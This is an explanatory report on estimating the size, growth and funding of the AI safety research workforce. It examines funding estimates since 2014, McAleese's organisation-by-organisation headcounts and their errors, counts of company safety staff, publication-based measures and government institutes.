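# Measuring the growth of the AI safety research workforce and its funding

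## What is being counted, and where the field stood in the late 2010s

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether people misuse a system or the system pursues goals its makers did not intend. It has only recently become a field with its own institutes and donors. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) reports that nearly all of the work in 2014 took place at two institutes: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists about 100 organisations.

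AI safety work falls into two broad kinds, technical research and governance. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey 2017) distinguished misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which concern how powerful actors will respond to the arrival of such systems. Technical safety researchers work mostly on misalignment. They study a model's internal activity to find out what it is computing (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), or change the training so that a model behaves as its makers intend (alignment training). Governance work concerns how governments and companies regulate and oversee AI, and includes policy research, advice to ministries and public campaigning. Some authors call it non-technical safety work. In the 2010s the usual name was strategy research. Robert Wiblin's early profile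 of the problem for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gave one of the questions in strategy research as how countries might avoid an arms race over machine intelligence.

Safety researchers work at non-profit institutes, in university groups, at AI companies and, since 2023, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, pay for their own safety teams. Most of the non-profits depend on philanthropy, above all on Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), where Dewey ran grant-making on AI risk.

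### Narrow and broad definitions

There is no official register of AI safety researchers, so anyone counting them must decide whom to include. A narrow definition includes only the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, while a broad one includes anyone whose research reduces serious risk from AI, whoever employs them.

A computer science professor might study why image classifiers fail on pictures altered to deceive them, with funding from a national science agency. She publishes at general machine learning conferences and has never described her work as AI safety, but years later engineers use her methods to make chatbots harder to manipulate. The narrow definition leaves her out of the count, while the broad one includes her and her doctoral students, each as a whole person or a fraction of one.

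Universities employ so many computer scientists that crediting even a small share of their time to safety raises the total considerably. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) gives a mean of 196 technical researchers based on a database of safety organisations, and 580 based on a method that credited a share of academic computer science. (Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent disaster.) Much of the difference comes from academics who are credited for only part of their time.

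The narrow definition is still used because it is practical. Farquhar counted only organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. He left out mainstream computer science on verification and control, which might well have proved relevant, because its relevance and budgets were much harder to assess. The broad definition includes such work but requires a guess about what fraction of a large discipline counts.

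Some cases are hard to classify even under the narrow definition. Hilton excluded people still training for a safety career and engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might use but that have some other main purpose. In the comments on *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the 80,000 Hours profile that carried his estimate, he said he would not count even the time he had spent writing the profile.

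The choice of definition affects growth rates as well as totals, so measuring growth requires at least two counts that use the same definition. If one author counts narrowly in 2017 and another counts broadly in 2022, the rise between the two figures combines real hiring with a change of definition, and readers can't tell from the figures alone how much is due to each.

### Units

The stock is the number of people in the field at one date, and the flow is the number who enter or leave during a year. If a field has 100 people in January, and 30 join and 9 leave during the year, it has 121 people the following January. The field has grown by 21%, although the inflow was 30%. Training programmes usually publish the number of people entering, which measures recruitment. Calculating the field's growth also requires the number leaving.

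A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time, or several part-time workers whose hours add up to the same amount. The unit matters because many people in the field divide their week between safety research and other work. A professor who spends two days in five on safety research counts as 0.4 FTE.

Funding can be counted as commitments, which are sums promised, often over several years, or as disbursements, which are sums paid out. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, to pass on to researchers. Farquhar assumed that the institute's grantees spent none of the money in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because funds take months to pass through a university's accounts. An analyst who dated the whole gift to 2015 would record about three times what Farquhar thought the entire field spent that year, and might then report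 a collapse in 2016.

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at a constant percentage growth rate. A field that starts with N people and grows by a fraction g each year has N(1 + g)^t people after t years. Setting that equal to 2N and solving for t gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 21% a year, the rate McAleese fitted to technical researchers, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.191, or about 3.6 years. At 40% it is 0.693 / 0.336, or about 2.1 years. The formula holds only while the percentage stays constant. A field of 100 that adds 20 people every year doubles in five years and then needs ten more to double again.

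### Spending, 2014 to 2020

Farquhar's post, published first on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog and then on the site of the research group AI Impacts, gives the most careful of the early funding estimates. He tried to record spending under the year the work took place.

| Year | Estimated spending | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | 87% |
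| 2016 | $6.56 million | 100% |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | 60% |

The field roughly doubled each year between 2014 and 2016. Most of the increase in 2015 came from MIRI and the first researchers in industry; in 2016 it came mainly from Future of Life Institute grants and further hiring by companies. By then more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme. The growth was mainly in technical work, since spending on AI strategy rose by only about 20% in 2016.

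An early Open Philanthropy review of the area gave MIRI's 2014 revenue as $1,237,557 and FHI's annual budget for 2013 as about $1 million. The total of roughly $2.2 million is somewhat above Farquhar's 2014 figure of $1.75 million. A gap of about this size is to be expected, because FHI also studied other threats to humanity and Farquhar counted only the AI share of a mixed organisation's work.

The later figures are less certain. For companies, Farquhar estimated from conversations how much time each researcher gave to safety, then multiplied by a rough $300,000 per person for salary, overheads and computing. He warned that a lightly funded researcher who moved from a non-profit to OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his model while doing perhaps the same work. Several key researchers made such moves in 2016, so part of that year's doubling reflects higher costs per researcher.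 He called the 2017 number "a very loose guess", and it left out both a planned centre under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the next round of Future of Life Institute grants.

Wiblin gave $3 million for 2015 and $9 million for 2017. These figures are so close to Farquhar's that they probably come from the same work and should not count as independent confirmation.

Open Philanthropy, a large donor, then changed the scale of funding. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the foundation would make the subject a major priority. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* dates the announcement to 2016 and records a $30 million grant from the foundation to OpenAI in 2017, nearly three times Farquhar's forecast for the whole field that year. The grant was a commitment, and OpenAI did much besides safety research, so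 only part of it counts toward any year's safety spending. For 2020, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* put spending on the worst risks from AI at around $50 million. Compared with the $10.5 million forecast for 2017, that implies growth of about 68% a year, but different people produced the two figures by different methods, so the percentage shows little more than that funding kept growing quickly.

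### People, 2014 to 2019

Headcounts from these years are rougher than the budgets. Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe, and the real number may have been well below that. Farquhar found that MIRI, which he took to be the largest technical group, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. He estimated that Google DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents, most of whom had just arrived, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5. He based his company figures on hearsay about hiring.

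His funding figures allow a crude cross-check. MIRI had a budget of $1.75 million and seven research fellows, or $250,000 per researcher including support staff and rent. At that rate, the $6.56 million for 2016 would have paid for about 26 researchers. The true number was probably higher, because doctoral students cost much less and some of the new strategy groups paid little or nothing, but reaching 100 would have required a very large share of such low-cost researchers.

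Retrospective estimates for the same years have a different problem, illustrated by McAleese's model, which gave each organisation its present headcount for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010 and listed with 30 safety researchers in 2025, was therefore counted as having 30 in 2016, whereas Farquhar had found three or four. The model put about 50 technical FTE in the field in 2015. A reader who remembered the period said he would have guessed at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

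Overestimating the starting headcount makes growth look slower than it was. Growth to the roughly 600 technical FTE that McAleese counted in 2025 averaged 28% a year if the field had 50 people in 2015, and 35% if it had 30. That 20-person difference is well within the uncertainty of the 2015 figure.

The AI Watch database, which Issa Rice built with a few contributors, records individuals. Its code dates from October 2017. For each person, it lists positions at organisations connected with AI safety, with start and end dates where the compilers knew them. In the June 2024 version of *AI Watch*, the number of positions starting each year rose steeply, from 257 in 2014 to 627 in 2016 and 872 in 2019.

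Counting the field in the 2010s from AI Watch's start and end dates gives a number that is far too high. Subtracting recorded ends from recorded starts up to the end of 2017 leaves 2,135 open positions, at a time when Wiblin put the whole field below 100 people. One reason is that 6,172 of the database's 9,061 positions have no end date, though many of those people have surely moved on. Another is that one person can hold several positions. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, appears under ten organisations. The largest reason may be that AI Watch defines the field broadly. It lists 363 people at OpenAI, most of them with no special connection to safety, and Rice describes a listing as "mostly a sociological indication" of association with the field. The database is still useful for finding names and tracing one person's career.

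Open Philanthropy's review also reports that when the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for Musk's money in 2015, it received more than 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million in total. This figure bears on the broad definition. Few of the applicants can have been safety researchers under any narrow definition, but the number of academics willing to do such work for pay was already several times the number doing it.

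### Why the growth rate matters

Progress in a research field depends on the work that goes into it, which can vary greatly from year to year. Jonah Sinick, co-author of a post for MIRI on how to measure the field of AI, argued that funding, computing power and researcher-years (one researcher working for one year), adjusted for the quality of the researchers, are better guides to progress in AI than the passage of time. The same reasoning applies to safety research, and it matters in practice because the work is only useful if it arrives before the systems it is meant to make safe.

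A field that starts with N researchers and grows steadily at an annual rate g supplies N((1 + g)^T − 1) / ln(1 + g) researcher-years over T years. Over five years, a field that starts with 1,000 researchers supplies 5,000 researcher-years with no growth, about 8,400 at 21% annual growth, and about 13,000 at 40%.

Growth also means more of the work happens late in the period. At 40% growth, about 7,800 of the 13,000 researcher-years fall in the last two years. If dangerous systems arrived after three years instead of five, the field would have done about 5,200 researcher-years by then, 60% less than planned, compared with 40% less for a field of constant size.

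## Counting people organisation by organisation

Most estimates of the field's size start from a list of organisations. An analyst works out how many people at each one do AI safety work and adds up the figures. Stephen McAleese has done this twice, in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. He published the figures for each organisation both times, so anyone can check the entries and redo the sums.

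### The steps

In 2025 McAleese began by collecting the names of organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a mentored research programme for people entering the field, also shared data on organisations. McAleese recorded the year each organisation opened and, if it had shut, the year it closed.

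He then estimated each organisation's FTEs, making what he called an intuitive guess based on its staff page, LinkedIn and its publications. At the large AI companies, where only some employees work on safety, he read research agendas and publications and tried to count teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

Last, he added up the headcounts of the organisations that existed in each year. Suppose group A opened in 2016 and has 10 people today, group B opened in 2021 and has 20, and group C had 5 people from 2018 until it closed in 2024. The total for 2025 is 30. The total for 2019 is harder because it depends on how many people A had that year, which a list of today's headcounts doesn't include.

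The 2022 count was more explicit about its evidence. McAleese ranked his sources from most to least reliable: web pages naming all of an organisation's researchers, people who worked there, lists of authors taken from publications, and LinkedIn's employee figures. He gave every row a low estimate, a high estimate and a best guess. He counted engineers and analysts as researchers.

That table also had an "Other" row of 80 people outside the listed groups, including independent researchers, participants in training programmes and graduate students. McAleese first based this row on authors on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish. A reader pointed out that four or five of that year's leading authors already worked at listed organisations. McAleese then checked six months of authors one by one and kept only those he had not counted elsewhere.

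### The results

| | 2022 | September 2025, first figures | September 2025, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 277 | 620 | 604 |
| Non-technical FTEs | 86 | 489 | 500 |
| Total | 363 | 1,109 | 1,104 |

McAleese rounded the 2022 figures to 300 and 100, for a total of 400, which added 37 people, or 10%. He rounded the 2025 figures to 600 and 500. There are two 2025 columns because he posted the analysis on two discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, and the LessWrong copy includes later corrections.

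For 2022 he also gave a range of 99 to 558 technical researchers. He got it by adding up all the low estimates and then all the high ones, which assumes that he was wrong in the same direction about every group at once. If the errors were independent, some would cancel, and the error in the total would be

√(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

where each d is the distance between a row's best guess and its low (or high) estimate. Applied to the 22 rows of the 2022 table, this gives a range of roughly 200 to 375. The truth about the errors probably lies between the two assumptions, since one person with one definition made all the guesses. Neither range allows for groups that he never listed. The 2025 tables have no ranges at all.

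### Errors in the tables

The technical table first published in 2025 listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, in two rows, one with 10 FTEs and the other with 40. A reader asked whether the rows were meant to separate the core team from volunteers. McAleese answered that the duplicate was a mistake, and the corrected table has one row with 30 FTEs.

The first version also contained an addition error: its rows sum to 649, not the printed 645. The corrected rows sum to 629, which matches the text, and removing three closed groups with 25 people in total leaves 604. The footer under the corrected table still reads 70 organisations and 645 FTEs, although the table now has 69 rows. For non-technical work, the corrected version's text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but its table still has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. The differences are small, but 604 and 489 are the safer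 figures because published rows support them.

The two counts give conflicting founding dates for some organisations. The 2022 table listed two researchers at the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, yet the 2025 table dates its founding to 2023. The 2025 table also changed DeepMind's founding year from 2012 to 2010, and that of Sam Bowman's group at New York University from 2020 to 2022. These dates don't affect the 2025 total, but they are used to calculate the totals for earlier years.

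The technical table also mixes researchers with people who run programmes for researchers. *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) names ten field-building organisations, which mainly recruit, train or house people. The table lists five of them as technical research groups: Apart, MATS, the co-working centre Constellation, the London Initiative for AI Safety and PIBBSS, which brings in researchers from other disciplines. Together they account for 83 of the 604 technical FTEs, or 14%. In 2022 McAleese had put "meta-level work" under non-technical research. Moving these five groups there would cut the technical total to 521 without changing the overall total.

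An auditor with limited time should check the largest organisations first. The UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the evaluations group METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29) make up 35% of the technical total. Of the 66 active groups, 38 have five people or fewer, and together these make up only 21%. Miscounting METR's staff by a third would change the total more than leaving out two typical small groups.

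### Comparing 2022 with 2025

The two technical counts rise from 277 to 604, or 30% a year. Part of that increase comes from McAleese searching more thoroughly in 2025 and adding many groups that already existed at the time of the first count. Comparing the rows for individual organisations separates these additions from hiring.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Total in 2022 | 277 | 86 |
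| Net change at groups named in 2022, closures included | +26 | +90 |
| Groups founded by 2022 but first listed in 2025 | +143 | +128 |
| Groups founded after 2022 | +238 | +195 |
| "Other" row dropped | −80 | −10 |
| Total in 2025 | 604 | 489 |

(The split uses the founding dates in the 2025 tables, apart from the Prague group, and treats Vincent Conitzer's row as the Carnegie Mellon lab that the 2022 table named.)

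The technical groups that McAleese listed in 2022 grew only from 197 people to 223 in total, because three of them closed, offsetting hiring at Anthropic, DeepMind, Apart and others. Most of the overall increase came from groups founded since 2022. Another 143 FTEs work at groups that had no row in 2022, although the table's dates show they were already open. Some of their members may have been counted that year under "Other", which had a similar mix of trainees and independent researchers.

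The number of people those overlooked groups had in 2022 is unknown, but the possible values set limits on the growth rate. The estimates here exclude "Other", which has no row in 2025. If the overlooked groups were already at their full size in 2022, the field had 340 technical FTEs and has since grown by 21% a year. If they had nobody, it had 197 and has grown by 45% a year. The 30% from the published totals lies inside this range, which is too wide to show whether growth sped up.

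The non-technical figures depend even more on which organisations are listed. The published totals imply growth of 78% a year. The same calculation gives a range of 34% to 86%, and the lower end is easier to believe, because think tanks such as the Ada Lovelace Institute (founded in 2018) and the AI Now Institute (2017) were already established when McAleese added them. As evidence from outside the tables, he notes that the number of researchers using the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so some of the rise could come from academics applying a newly popular term to existing work.

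### Staff held constant from the founding year

The most serious flaw in the 2025 analysis is in its estimates for earlier years, which give each group its 2025 headcount in every year since its founding. McAleese confirmed this to a reader on LessWrong.

For 2010 the table lists only DeepMind, with 30 people, and MIRI and FHI, with 10 each. The model's total for that year is therefore 50 technical FTEs, 60% of them at DeepMind, a start-up that had only just opened. Growth from 50 to 604 in 2025 is 18% a year, a doubling every 4.2 years. If the three groups instead had 10 safety researchers between them in 2010, growth to the same 2025 headcount would be 31% a year, a doubling every 2.5 years.

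In 2022 McAleese had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from almost nothing at its founding to its headcount at the time. The next table applies both assumptions to the corrected 2025 list. The straight-line column starts each organisation with one person and ends at its 2025 headcount or, if it closed, its listed headcount in 2024. The last column gives the figures that *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* collected from other sources, along with the post's own count for 2022.

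| Year | Constant staff | Straight-line growth | Estimates from outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 50 | 9 | |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 | |
| 2017 | 110 | 43 | about 30 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 | about 50 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 | 277 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | |

The figure of 30 for 2017 comes from a Twitter thread by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who later said he had written it off the top of his head. The figure of 50 for 2020 comes from a Vox article. The straight line is much closer to these early estimates than the constant model is, though still above them. For 2022, the constant model is too high by over 100 and the straight line is too low by about as much. McAleese thought the straight line more realistic but warned that it fails for organisations that grow quickly and then level off. Several of the largest groups in his table are only two or three years old, so a slow, even rise describes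 their growth poorly.

In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016. In 2025 he raised that estimate to more than 100. A reader noticed that his revisions to past years always went up. The reader suggested that McAleese kept discovering groups that had been at work for years, and that the current count was therefore probably too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese replied that he had both added organisations and changed the model. For 2016, nearly all of the increase came from the switch to holding staff constant. The table above shows that the straight-line assumption gives only 34 people for that year, even with the 2025 list of organisations.

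The reader's conclusion may still be roughly right, based on other evidence. The overlooked groups had 143 technical FTEs, so the 2022 total could have been too low by up to about 50%, though the "Other" row may already have included some of them.

The same change of assumption affects the growth rates McAleese fitted, which were 28% a year in 2022 and 21% in 2025. Assuming constant staffing lowers the fitted rate even if nothing else changes, so the drop is not evidence of a slowdown.

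### Who is missing and who should not be there

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted people working at AI safety organisations, which left out academics who do safety research full-time but call it something else. The researcher accepted that some staff at the listed organisations do other work, but expected the count to miss more people than it wrongly included. McAleese agreed that he was using the number of people at these organisations as a proxy for the number working on AI safety, and said he might add an "other" category. The 2022 table had included an "other" row, which made up 29% of that year's technical total.

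The figures for CHAI show how inaccurate a headcount taken from a website can be. In 2022 McAleese first put the group at 30 people, then cut this to 25 after comments, one of which noted that many people on its site did no safety research. In 2025 he put it at 10. The CHAI researcher estimated 18 technical FTEs in a comment that year and added that even the group's web page was an imperfect guide, because it listed such people. A reader who compared the two tables without seeing this comment would conclude that CHAI had lost more than half its researchers in three years.

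The same commenter said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call their work AI safety, and gave the website of one in Beijing as an example. The technical table lists one Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, or under 2% of the total. McAleese asked readers to tell him about missing groups. One plausible cause of the gap is searching in English, and having someone who reads Chinese build that part of the list would fix that.

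The size of the gap in the list can be estimated by comparing it with a list that someone else has made. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gathered papers from AI safety groups for a study of the research literature. Take 18 of the organisations it names. Thirteen appear somewhere in McAleese's tables. The other five are the Autonomous Agents Research Group, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google Research and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If McAleese's list caught 13 in 18 of all organisations, his 108 distinct organisations imply a total of

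108 × 18 / 13 ≈ 150

Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in the next. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. Here, both are more likely to include well-known English-speaking groups, so 150 is more likely too low than too high as a count of organisations. The effect on headcount is smaller. The median group in the technical table has five people, and 42 missing groups of that size would add about 210 FTEs, or a fifth of the total. Counting whole organisations could instead make the headcount too high. Google Research, for example, is a huge laboratory, and only a small part of it would belong in the count.

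Overcounting is most likely among broad governance institutes. The 2025 table listed 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but a member of the centre wrote that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of highly advanced AI. The rest covered AI ethics and the humanities. He expected the same to be true of other institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction for each organisation, had sometimes guessed too high, and could lower his figure for the centre.

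In 2022 McAleese first counted 10 people at the Leverhulme Centre, then cut the figure to 4 after a reader objected and he checked the staff list. A quarter of the 2025 figure of 25 is about 6, close to the corrected 2022 figure, which suggests that the 25 covers the centre's whole staff. The same reader had argued that the non-technical total for 2022 should be about 55 and that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, had well under 10 researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept CSET at 10 for 2022 and raised it to 20 for 2025. Counting only a quarter of the staff listed for the Leverhulme Centre, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CSET would take 45 FTEs, or 9%, off the non-technical total of 489.

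The same question applies to the largest row in that table, the European AI Office, which is the European Commission's body for AI regulation. It is listed at 50 FTEs, a tenth of the non-technical total. A count of only the officials who work on severe risks from advanced models would be lower than one that also included those who work on the rest of the EU's AI rules, so 50 cannot be right for both definitions.

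Readers also questioned the table's figures for companies. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed, and another was surprised at how few researchers Anthropic had. McAleese conceded that his counts might be too low, since both companies had grown quickly and many of their staff work on safety only part of the time.

### Repeating the count

No one seems to have published a full count for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives a rough estimate for AI companies alone, suggesting that their safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people at most. McAleese's rows for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta add up to 90 technical and 20 non-technical FTEs. The two figures may well be compatible, since Olson's "safety-oriented roles" could include jobs that McAleese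 left out.

Someone who wants to make the 2026 count could work through these steps.

1. Write down the definition before collecting names, fix a single date for every headcount, and decide in advance where training programmes, funders and regulators go.
2. Build the list from at least two sources that different people compiled, and calculate the overlap. Ask Chinese-speaking researchers to compile the Chinese part.
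3. Give each organisation one identifier and search for repeats. Where an organisation has both technical and governance staff, as OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute do, give each team its own row and check that nobody is in both.
4. Record total staff and the share working on safety in separate columns. A reader who disagrees with the share can then change it without redoing the research.
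5. Write to the 20 largest organisations and ask them for both numbers. For employers too big to check by hand, take a systematic sample of staff profiles. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) did this for consulting firms, using LinkedIn résumés to estimate how many machine-learning researchers they employ.
6. Keep a row for people outside the listed organisations, and check each name against the staff lists.
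7. Look up past headcounts in archived copies of staff pages. Where none survives, calculate the history under both constant and straight-line staffing and report the two results.
8. Give every row a low and a high estimate, and say whether the range for the total treats the errors as independent.
9. Recount 2022 and 2025 with the new list and the new definition, and calculate growth only from the recounted figures.
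10. Let a spreadsheet formula produce every total, and put a date on each version, so that a correction to one row reaches the text, the table and the copies on other sites.

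## Counting people in companies, universities and governments

A list of safety organisations works well when an organisation's whole staff does safety work. It tends to miss the safety engineer at a company of several thousand people, the professor whose department mostly studies other things, and the official in a ministry with many other responsibilities. Finding these people takes staff profiles for companies, publications for universities, and official staffing figures for governments.

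### Frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies do not publish the size of their safety staff. They declined to give Olson figures for her March 2026 column, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm whose software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. The full column, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

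Six months earlier, McAleese had estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had 105 technical and governance FTEs in total, including 40 at Anthropic. Hiring may explain some of the gap, but Glass.ai also used a much wider definition. It counted people working on computer security or on keeping chatbots from driving users into psychosis, as well as safety fellows on temporary contracts and bug bounty participants, who are usually outsiders paid for reporting flaws.

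Job titles can push the error the other way. A "member of technical staff" might train a model to write better code or train it not to deceive its users. Glass.ai tried to include safety researchers with such titles, but a profile that lists only a title gives little to judge by. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, though none offered a different number. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams. The companies have an interest in a higher figure, but Anthropic's objection is fair against any count that relies on team names. If another 1% of the 11,000 employees turned out to work mainly on safety, the count would rise by 110.

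A random sample would narrow the uncertainty about how many employees with uninformative titles work on safety. Suppose 3,000 employees have such titles, and an analyst checks the papers, talks and earlier jobs of 200 chosen at random. If 10 of them work on safety, the estimate is 5%, or 150 people. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), about 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% range is roughly 2% to 8%, or 60 to 240 people.

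Publications can also be used to estimate how many people work on safety. In 2022 McAleese counted the distinct authors of DeepMind papers tagged as safety research and sorted OpenAI's publications by hand. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* describes a program that goes through every item on the OpenAI and Anthropic blogs and in DeepMind's publications index to calculate the share that concerns safety. Author lists can identify safety researchers whose job titles don't indicate what they work on. However, safety's share of publications is a poor guide to its share of staff, because AI companies typically keep the details of how they build their most powerful models secret. If a company publishes its safety research but keeps its other methods private, its publications will overstate the share of its staff who work on safety.

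Safety's share of total staff also depends on how many salespeople a company hires. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of open vacancies at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. If a company with 1,000 employees, 50 of them in safety, hires 250 salespeople, the safety share falls from 5% to 4% although its research has not changed. Safety's share of research and engineering staff is therefore a better measure for comparing safety work with work on making models more capable.

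Reorganisations also distort counts based on team names. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, and promised 20% of its computing power for safety research. Less than a year later, both leaders stepped down and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never gave the team the resources it had promised. A count based on team names would have dropped every member when the team closed, whereas a count of individuals would have dropped only those who left OpenAI from the company's total, and only those who gave up safety work from the field's total.

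The turnover continued into 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February, and the research scientist Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI early that year. Two departures barely change a total of 373, even if one is a team leader. Olson argues in Mint that some projects with few staff attract publicity out of proportion to their size. One person was the main author of the 84-page set of principles that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, and a core team of roughly a dozen did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein structure. These examples are also a reason not to treat headcount as a measure of output.

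### Universities

Analysts usually count university researchers from a set of papers. They have to decide which papers are safety research, identify the authors, and estimate what share of their time each author spends on safety.

The largest such dataset comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that uses a machine-learning model to identify safety articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that there were about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023 and that output grew 312% over the period, or 33% a year. ETO warns that the model sometimes labels other work as safety research, and the count covers only articles with English titles and abstracts.

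An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, gave about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, with annual output up 315% over that period. The 50% increase between the two totals is not a one-year growth rate, because the periods share five of their six years. The difference of 15,000 should equal output in 2023 minus output in 2017. Steady growth of 33% a year would make that difference only about 11,000. Rounding, uneven growth or changes to the database could account for the rest, so growth rates should come from a single edition.

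The newest country figures from ETO cover 2019 to 2024.

| Country | Safety articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 11% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 36% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 19% |

The American and Chinese rows both imply a world total of about 56,000 articles. China's 12% share is a minimum, because some articles give no author affiliations and the data exclude articles published only in Chinese. In McAleese's tables, Chinese organisations have 45 of 1,093 FTEs, or 4%. ETO counts articles rather than people and uses a broader definition, but a gap that wide supports the complaint that McAleese's list misses Chinese groups.

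ETO's definition is much broader, with topics that include algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). McAleese's 2022 definition expressly excluded AI bias. Under a narrower classification, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, had 9 safety papers in 2019 and 954 in 2026. The 2019 count is far too small a base for a growth rate, but the gap between these counts and the thousands of articles a year in ETO's data shows how much the total depends on the classifier.

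About a year and a half after his 2022 count, McAleese wrote, in reply to a forum question from Vaipan, that academic safety work had probably grown faster than the new organisations. The conference papers also help to test this. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 did, or 16%. The other 804 had no known backer of either kind, which fits his view, though company staff, not academics, will have written some of them.

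Turning papers into FTEs works best author by author. If a researcher published eight papers in a year and two were on safety, she counts as 2/8, or 0.25 FTE, and the field's total is the sum over all authors. The method requires telling apart people with the same name. It also assumes that every paper takes the same effort, and it ignores the time that professors spend teaching. Without data on individuals there is a shortcut:

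FTE = P × a / r

where P is the number of safety papers in a year, a is the average number of authors per paper, and r is the number of papers a full-time researcher co-writes in a year. With five authors per paper and four papers per researcher, both assumed for illustration, the 804 papers represent about 1,000 FTEs. Four authors and six papers would give 540, while six authors and three papers would give 1,600. The result describes work done some months before the conference, and misses anyone who published elsewhere or not at all.

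Google Scholar profiles are quicker to count. The number of people using the label "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, or about 88% a year. McAleese had already counted most of the 45 elsewhere, so the label added only about 8 researchers.

The number of people using such labels grows partly through fashion. A law professor who has written about data protection for a decade can easily add "AI governance" to a profile, and has a reason to once funders and journals start using the phrase. Few people delete a label when their interests change, so the total rises more easily than it falls. To separate new work from relabelling, an analyst could sample 50 of the 300 profiles and check what each person was publishing before 2022. If most were already writing about the regulation of AI, the field grew much less than the number of people using the label.

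### Governments

McAleese's 2025 tables include five official or government-linked bodies, none of which existed at the time of his 2022 count.

| Body | Founded | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | 75 (50 technical, 25 governance) |
| European AI Office | 2024 | 50 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute | 2023 | 10 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | 10 |
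| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | 2024 | 5 |
| Total | | 150 |

These 150 government staff account for about a fifth of the rise in his total between 2022 and 2025, and half of them work at one British institute. Government staffing changes in steps because one political decision can create a body of 75 people and another could close it. Such decisions are weak evidence of how many researchers want to enter the field.

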